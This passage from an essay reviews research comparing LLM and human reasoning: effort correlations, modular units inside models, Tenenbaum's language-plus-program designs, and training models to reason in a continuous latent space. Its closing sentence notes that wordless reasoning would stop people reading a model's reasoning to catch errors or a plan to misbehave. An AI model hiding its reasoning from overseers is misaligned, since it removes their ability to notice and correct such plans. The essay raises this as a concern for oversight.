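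Sripada doesn't mention Fedorenko when presenting this evidence, and much of it concerns language and memory more than reasoning. Misreading the sentence about the horse is a parsing error, and Fedorenko attributes parsing to the language network, which she already thinks resembles early LLMs. A sceptic could accept this similarity and still deny that LLMs reason like people. The comparison of reasoning models with people by Fedorenko's group is a more direct test.

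### The cost of thinking

In November 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Fedorenko and three colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which compares people's response times with models' token counts. The table combines details from Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) and Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which both reused the study's data and tasks.

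| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 for both kinds of arithmetic |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Working out relations, such as A to C from A to B and B to C | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 |
| ARC, puzzles with coloured grids | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

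For at least three of the tasks, the human data came from earlier experiments by other groups. The researchers mainly used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone can download, and repeated the analysis with five other models, including two from OpenAI.

Within a task, the correlation between R1's token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57, which means token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in how long people take over problems of the same type. The correlation between the averages for whole tasks was 0.97, but it is less informative because it rests on seven points and the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. When Hu and Wang used OpenAI's models on six of the tasks, leaving out ARC, the correlation between task averages was about 0.89.

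De Varda and colleagues concluded that reasoning models match people both in which problems they solve and in how much effort the solutions take, but not that the models work the way the brain does. In later replies to critics, they defended the match as a similarity in how people and models distribute effort, which leaves open whether they follow the same steps to a solution.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) make the main criticism in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They made one of OpenAI's models write more, less or nothing before answering, and in five of six tasks its accuracy hardly changed. If the written steps were the effort of solving the problem, removing them should have lowered accuracy. They suggest that models have merely learned from training examples that hard problems come with long solutions.

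Hu and Wang answer part of this. They found that the model's effort setting caps the length of its output but barely changes how much it writes on arithmetic, so changing the setting is a weak test. This doesn't explain the condition with no written steps. But they also found that the models wrote more for the harder kind of sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons. They cite an experiment on models that had learned only by imitating a reasoning model's written solutions. These models kept the style, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they had imitated. That counts against the idea that the match comes from copying long examples.

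In Wang's reanalysis, people who solved an ARC puzzle spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed the same puzzle, partly because some who failed gave up early. The models' failed attempts, by contrast, were longer than their successful ones. Intuitive reasoning showed a similar but less clear pattern. So broadly the same problems are hard for people and models, but a model tends to keep writing when it is making no progress.

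Arthur extended the comparison to abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for an observation. He gave 120 people 160 very short stories, each with a beginning, an ending and two possible middles. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. After adjusting for problem length, seven reasoning models' correlations with human response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. R1 reached 0.33, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training, reached 0.20 when Arthur told it to think step by step. The difference was not statistically significant, so this experiment doesn't show that reasoning training made the model more humanlike.

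### What the systems have achieved

Riley's forecast was about what LLMs would be able to do, so their achievements are more direct evidence on it than correlations with human response times. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that these systems understand the world as people do, but she lists some of their successes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, and have helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

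The evaluation group METR measures how long a task models can complete, using mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. METR estimated this at about an hour for the best models in March 2025, and it has risen steeply since.

These results show that systems built on LLMs can solve hard reasoning problems. The Olympiad's organisers set new problems each year, so the systems could not simply have memorised the solutions. Fedorenko's finding about the brain still holds, but anyone who took it as a reason to expect these systems to fail at such problems was wrong.

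The results don't show that the systems found their solutions in anything like the way a person would, because a proof can be correct however it was found. They also don't show that word prediction alone would have been enough, because none of the systems was a pure word predictor.

### What further training adds

Word prediction trains a model to produce the next word in a text, whether or not the text is true. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whatever leads to a correct answer, and de Varda told MIT that "the models explore the problem space themselves". A model trained this way still reads and writes text, but it no longer learns only from what people have written. Developers then add tools, such as programs that run code or check proofs, which give the model feedback on its mistakes.

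DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so the two can be roughly compared. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1 uses few tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones, although it sometimes overthinks the simple ones. In Wang's reanalysis, V3 solved only 4.5% of the ARC puzzles, and the length of its answers was unrelated to the time people took. For the reasoning models, the relation was weak but reliable.

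Mahowald and colleagues observed in 2024 that functional competence often depended on specialised further training, and the history since then fits this well. Sceptics can also cite it as evidence that scaling up word prediction was not enough. That claim is much narrower than the claim that LLMs cannot think, and even it isn't proven. Sripada compares what a model gets from word prediction to LEGO pieces, which reinforcement learning then assembles into something useful. If he is right, most of the ingredients of reasoning come from text, and the later training teaches the model to use them. The evidence so far fits both this view and the view that reinforcement learning creates much of the ability itself.

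### Uneven performance

The sceptics' best remaining reply, which Mitchell makes in her essay for The Yale Review, is that solving hard problems isn't the same as understanding them. She grants that text contains an enormous amount of information about the world, and that further training has made chatbots more than language models. But people who are good at one thing are usually good at similar things, and this often isn't true of AI systems.

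One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem about a boy picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse with additions like this. Mitchell also points out that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. One network seemed good at recognising malignant skin lesions, but had partly learned to look for the ruler that doctors often put next to them in photographs.

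The kiwi test used models that are now out of date, so it can't show what today's systems do. But METR's measure is compatible with Mitchell's point. A model still fails about half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon, and METR relies mainly on software tasks, whose results are relatively easy to check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, because the training needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Success in mathematics and programming may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

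The evidence on whether models make humanlike mistakes is mixed. Wang's finding that models keep going when they are failing supports Mitchell. Arthur's results go against her, because people chose the right explanation 82.5% of the time on stories that R1 got right but only 47.8% of the time on stories it got wrong. The second figure is slightly worse than guessing, so some of those stories may have a doubtful official answer, and R1's agreement with people on them would be weak evidence about reasoning.

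Uneven ability is also not proof that a system doesn't think. G.S., one of the two patients in the study by Kean and colleagues, had a very poor grasp of grammar but did well on the puzzles, and nobody concludes from this that he can't reason. Mitchell could fairly answer that G.S.'s difficulties are all with language, which psychologists know how to distinguish from reasoning, whereas models that could do a sum got it wrong when the problem also mentioned small kiwis. To find out whether current models still have this weakness, researchers would have to test them on many versions of the same problem, and brain scans have no bearing on the result.

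## Designs that separate language from reasoning

If language and reasoning are separate in people, designers could try to separate them in machines too. Mahowald and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In architectural modularity, designers join components made for different jobs, such as a language model and a calculator it can call. In emergent modularity, they train a single network and specialised parts form inside it, perhaps encouraged by the designers' choice of architecture or training data.

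Mahowald and colleagues base their reasons partly on the brain and partly on the state of AI at the time. More training text had greatly improved LLMs' grasp of grammar but had improved their reasoning less consistently, and developers were already adding outside tools. Mahowald and colleagues add that modular systems can learn from less data and cope better with unfamiliar problems. They take the human brain as a guide because it is a good example of general intelligence, but it is only one example. Their "most fail-safe path" is meant to produce AI that uses language as people do, and an AI system could be very capable without doing that.

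### Tenenbaum's proposal

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and a co-author of that paper, has since made a detailed case for the architectural route. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, an essay in the journal Daedalus, proposes using an LLM to handle language and a probabilistic program to do the reasoning. A probabilistic program is code that describes the ways a situation might be and how likely each of them is. His main example is a series of races between pairs of athletes, and it works like this:

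1. The LLM translates each sentence into code. "Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay" becomes `condition(lost({team1: ['val', 'gale'], team2: ['sam', 'kay'], race: 1}))`, which tells the program to consider only possibilities in which this happened. A question, such as how hard Sam tried, becomes a `query`.
2. The LLM writes down, in English, some background assumptions that might matter, for example that athletes differ in strength and that stronger ones probably try harder.
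3. The LLM turns these assumptions into a program that defines strength, effort and losing. Until then, "lost" is only a label.
4. The program calculates how probable each answer is, given the results of the races.

A much simpler program than Tenenbaum's can show the last step. Suppose that every athlete is either weak (1 point) or strong (2 points) with equal probability, that the pair with more points wins, and that a coin decides ties. The program goes through every combination of weak and strong athletes and weighs each by how well it predicts the results.

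| What the program has learned so far | Probability that Sam is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale | 69% |
| Val and Harper then beat Sam and Ness | 50% |
| Kay was half asleep in the first race, so she counts as weak | 64% |

If Kay was tired and contributed little to the win, Sam probably contributed more. The program's calculation produces this conclusion without a specific rule about tired partners. The main attraction of the approach is that, once the program exists, its conclusions are consistent with its assumptions, and a person can read both.

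In earlier work, the LLM mostly did the first step, and researchers wrote at least part of the program themselves. Lionel Wong, Gabriel Grand, Tenenbaum and others described this version in *From Word Models to World Models* (2023). They argue that research on the brain's language network fits their use of LLMs as "mappings between language and meanings" rather than as complete reasoners.

The newer version, in which the system writes the whole program, is called a model synthesis architecture. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Tyler Brooke-Wilson proposed it in his doctoral thesis as a theory of how people think. A single program containing everything a person knows would be far too large to calculate with. On this theory, the mind instead builds a small model for each problem, using only the remembered pieces that seem relevant, and discards the model afterwards.

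*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compares a prototype's judgements with people's. Participants read race results and judged how strong the athletes were and how hard they had tried. Other participants suggested complications, such as a stomach virus or an energy drink, and the first group judged again with this information. According to Tenenbaum, the prototype's judgements were much closer to people's than those of an LLM reasoning in ordinary language. He calls the work preliminary, and the essay gives no figures for the difference.

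Tenenbaum also describes an experiment on intuitive physics. People read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged which colour would fall off more if someone bumped it. An LLM translated the descriptions into code for a physics simulation, and the simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier model had predicted the answers of people who saw pictures. He contrasts this with a January 2025 study in which LLMs that could process images were bad at judging whether a stack of blocks was stable. The comparison is at most suggestive, because those LLMs are now old and had to work from pictures, while the successful system was given a description in words and a simulator that already contained the physics.

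Both experiments measure how closely a system matches people. This is the right measure for a theory of the mind, but it is less useful for choosing how to build AI, because people make systematic errors when they judge how blocks will fall, and a good model of people reproduces those errors.

The prototype only partly separates language from reasoning. The LLM decides which facts are relevant, proposes that tiredness reduces effort, and writes the program, so only the final calculation happens outside it. Mahowald and colleagues would class knowing how tiredness affects a race as functional competence, which Fedorenko's language network does not provide. Tenenbaum acknowledges that he uses the LLM to stand in for memory and analogy as well as for translation, and he calls language "a medium of thought", which gives it a larger role than Fedorenko does. The prototype is a sensible division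 of labour between an LLM and a program, but it doesn't closely match the division in the brain.

The approach has been tried only on a small scale. Tenenbaum says it is much less developed than the industry's method of training ever larger LLMs. He wants larger experiments, which he thinks would cost a tiny fraction of what companies spend on LLMs. He expects that such a system could use a smaller LLM, since the LLM would not have to do the reasoning. That is plausible for translating sentences about blocks, but less so for the model synthesis architecture, where a bad guess about what matters produces a bad program that careful calculation can't repair.

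### Looking for separate parts inside LLMs

The emergent route raises the question of whether training has already produced separate parts in existing models, which researchers can test. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used Fedorenko's method to do this. They gave LLMs 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the strings. Then they disabled those units by setting their activity to zero.

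With these units disabled, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the researchers instead disabled the same number of randomly chosen units, it completed the sentence normally. They found the same pattern in all ten models they tested, and disabling as little as 0.125% of the units noticeably harmed performance on grammar tests.

The researchers also looked in ten LLMs for units that match the multiple demand and theory of mind networks, with the tasks neuroscientists use to find those networks in the brain. They found specialised units for hard mathematical problems in only three models and for reasoning about beliefs in only four.

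In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the search on a larger scale, with 11 LLMs and 5 models that also process images, and found less support for the method. Disabling the supposed reasoning units did no more harm than disabling random ones. On a mathematics test, disabling the units that had responded least did the most damage. Disabling the "mathematics" units also harmed social reasoning more than disabling the "social" units did.

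Han and colleagues found that LLMs do have separate parts for reasoning. Disabling the neurons for one formal reasoning task, such as arithmetic, cut accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0% and on tasks in other areas by 3.0%. The figures were 16.0% and 4.1% for physical reasoning, and 7.9% and 2.0% for social reasoning. Four of their six models also appear in the study by Jamaa and colleagues, so the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from the methods. Jamaa and colleagues chose units that were more active during one kind of task than another. Han and colleagues chose neurons whose activity affected the answer, which is closer to what both groups wanted to know.

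The two methods also lead to different conclusions about what happens to reasoning when a model's language ability is impaired. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't do any task posed in words, because it no longer understands the question. Han and colleagues' models lost almost none of their reasoning ability, but Han and colleagues disabled far fewer neurons, and their language tasks tested narrow points, such as whether a noun should be singular or plural. A model can get those wrong and still understand a physics problem. People with severe aphasia lose much more language than these models did, so the comparison with aphasia is limited.

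*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) criticises the borrowed method more generally. Some units in an LLM have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and setting these to zero can wreck the whole model. The garbled text about the fox might therefore show damage to the model as a whole rather than the loss of a language system. The criticism of zeroing is fair, but it is less clear that the method selects such units. The statistical test that AlKhamissi and colleagues used compares the difference in a unit's responses with how much those responses vary, so it does not favour large values as such.

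Hanna and colleagues instead studied ten tasks, five formal and five functional, in five LLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task almost as well as the whole model. If LLMs had a single language system like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should have shared many connections. Pairs of formal circuits shared a median of 15% of their connections, compared with 11% for a formal and a functional circuit. But when the researchers used the circuit for one task to do another, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, though still badly, and the tasks fell into separate groups.

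So whether LLMs have one language system is still open. Han and colleagues found substantial overlap among language tasks, but three of their eight tasks tested agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those", and a fourth tested agreement between subject and verb. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that LLMs use the same units for such tasks. Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks were more varied, ranging from grammar to knowing that a rose is a flower.

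Han and colleagues group logic with arithmetic and code, on the understanding that people use the brain's multiple demand network for all three. However, Kean and colleagues found that deduction mostly relies on other brain areas. If LLMs do use the same neurons for deduction and arithmetic, they differ from people in this respect too.

### Why separate parts might form

Biologists have suggested that the brain specialises to save energy, since it uses less when fewer neurons are active at once. Han and colleagues point out that this can't explain specialisation in LLMs, because LLM training doesn't penalise a network for using many neurons. They suggest that the cause is interference. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model may have to follow the grammar, rule out suspects, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons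 did all of this, the different kinds of information would get mixed up, and learning to do one task better could make the model worse at another.

The explanation is reasonable, but the study did not test it. Han and colleagues also compare brains and LLMs to bats and whales, which evolved echolocation separately, and conclude that specialisation may be a general feature of intelligent systems. But brains and LLMs are less independent than bats and whales, because LLMs learn from text that people wrote and may pick up some of their organisation from how people write about numbers, objects and each other. The researchers did check that similar vocabulary could not explain all of the overlap between tasks.

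Their finding about GPT-2 weakens the case for improving AI by separating language from thought, because GPT-2 had a broad division between the two and still could not reason. The larger models also have a finer division among kinds of reasoning. This may help them reason, or it may simply appear in any network that has learned to reason, however it learned.

### Encouraging separation in training

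Some researchers have tried to produce the specialisation deliberately. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided the layers of an existing language model into four "expert" modules, each corresponding to a network in the brain, and then trained the model further so that each module took on its intended function. This approach falls between the two routes, since the researchers defined the modules in advance but relied on training to specialise them.

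Disabling a module caused substantial drops in performance, which suggests that the model relies on its modules. According to the project's website, when the researchers applied the tests that neuroscientists use on people, the language test identified the language module and the test for the multiple demand network mainly identified the logic module. The theory of mind test failed to identify the social module, perhaps because it contains so few stories. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the model performed as well as or better than comparable models on tests of reasoning and of similarity to human behaviour. Separation also makes a model easier to inspect. The results are evidence that separation need not reduce performance, but they don't show that a model without such modules would reach a limit.

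*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model trained with a lighter constraint, which encourages an orderly spatial layout of units, as in the brain. The model processes text, images and sound. It developed areas that responded more strongly to language and to difficult arithmetic, along with a weaker one for reasoning about beliefs. Han and colleagues note that the study did not disable these areas to see what they do, so it shows a resemblance to the brain but does not yet show that the areas do different jobs.

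### Single networks with tools

The leading AI systems aren't much like any of these designs. Most of the computation happens in one large network, which can call on outside tools. Tenenbaum calls this arrangement "backward", because it makes language the source of thinking and everything else secondary. In his view, intelligence should start with a model of the world and use language as a tool.

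Mahowald and colleagues counted added tools as a form of architectural modularity, and by that standard the success of models with tools supports their view. But adding tools doesn't separate language from reasoning, because the network still has to identify the problem, choose a tool and interpret the result, all of which take reasoning. Models also solve many hard problems without tools. This is evidence against the view that designers have to build a separate reasoning system, but not against the view that separate parts help, since the network may have formed such parts itself.

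Modularity can then explain almost any success, because someone can cite a system as support if it has built-in modules, uses tools, or turns out to have specialised neurons. A fair test would train models with and without separate parts on the same data, with the same computing power, and compare how well they reason. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* comes closest to this, but its models did not consistently outperform comparable ones. Many companies already use "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text through only some of their components, but mainly to save computing power.

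### Reasoning without words

A third group of researchers uses the brain evidence to argue that a model should not have to reason in words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) cites brain scans showing that the language network is largely inactive during reasoning, and the *Nature* article's claim that language is for communication. These citations are accurate about people.

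When an ordinary LLM reasons step by step, it computes a long list of numbers, uses the list to choose a word, and takes that word as input for the next step. Choosing a word discards most of the information in the list. Hao and colleagues skipped the word and fed the list back into the model instead. They started with a GPT-2 model trained on written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with wordless ones.

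The wordless model got 97% right on a logic test that required searching through a network of invented categories, compared with 78% for a model that wrote out its steps. The researchers found signs that it could represent several possible next steps at once. It did worse on school mathematics problems, with 34% against 43%. Both models were based on GPT-2, which was already old, so the scores are useful only for comparing the two methods. Geiping and colleagues (2025) later built a larger model, with 3.5 billion parameters, that can run the same layers many times before producing each word, which lets it do more computation without writing more text.

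The brain evidence is a reason to try separating language from reasoning in a model, but it can't show that the separation will work, since even an LLM that writes out its steps doesn't compute only in words. Writing may also help a model in ways that have no equivalent in the language network, such as by keeping an intermediate result where the model can look it up. And if a model stops writing down its reasoning, people can no longer read it and notice a mistake or a plan to do something the model shouldn't.
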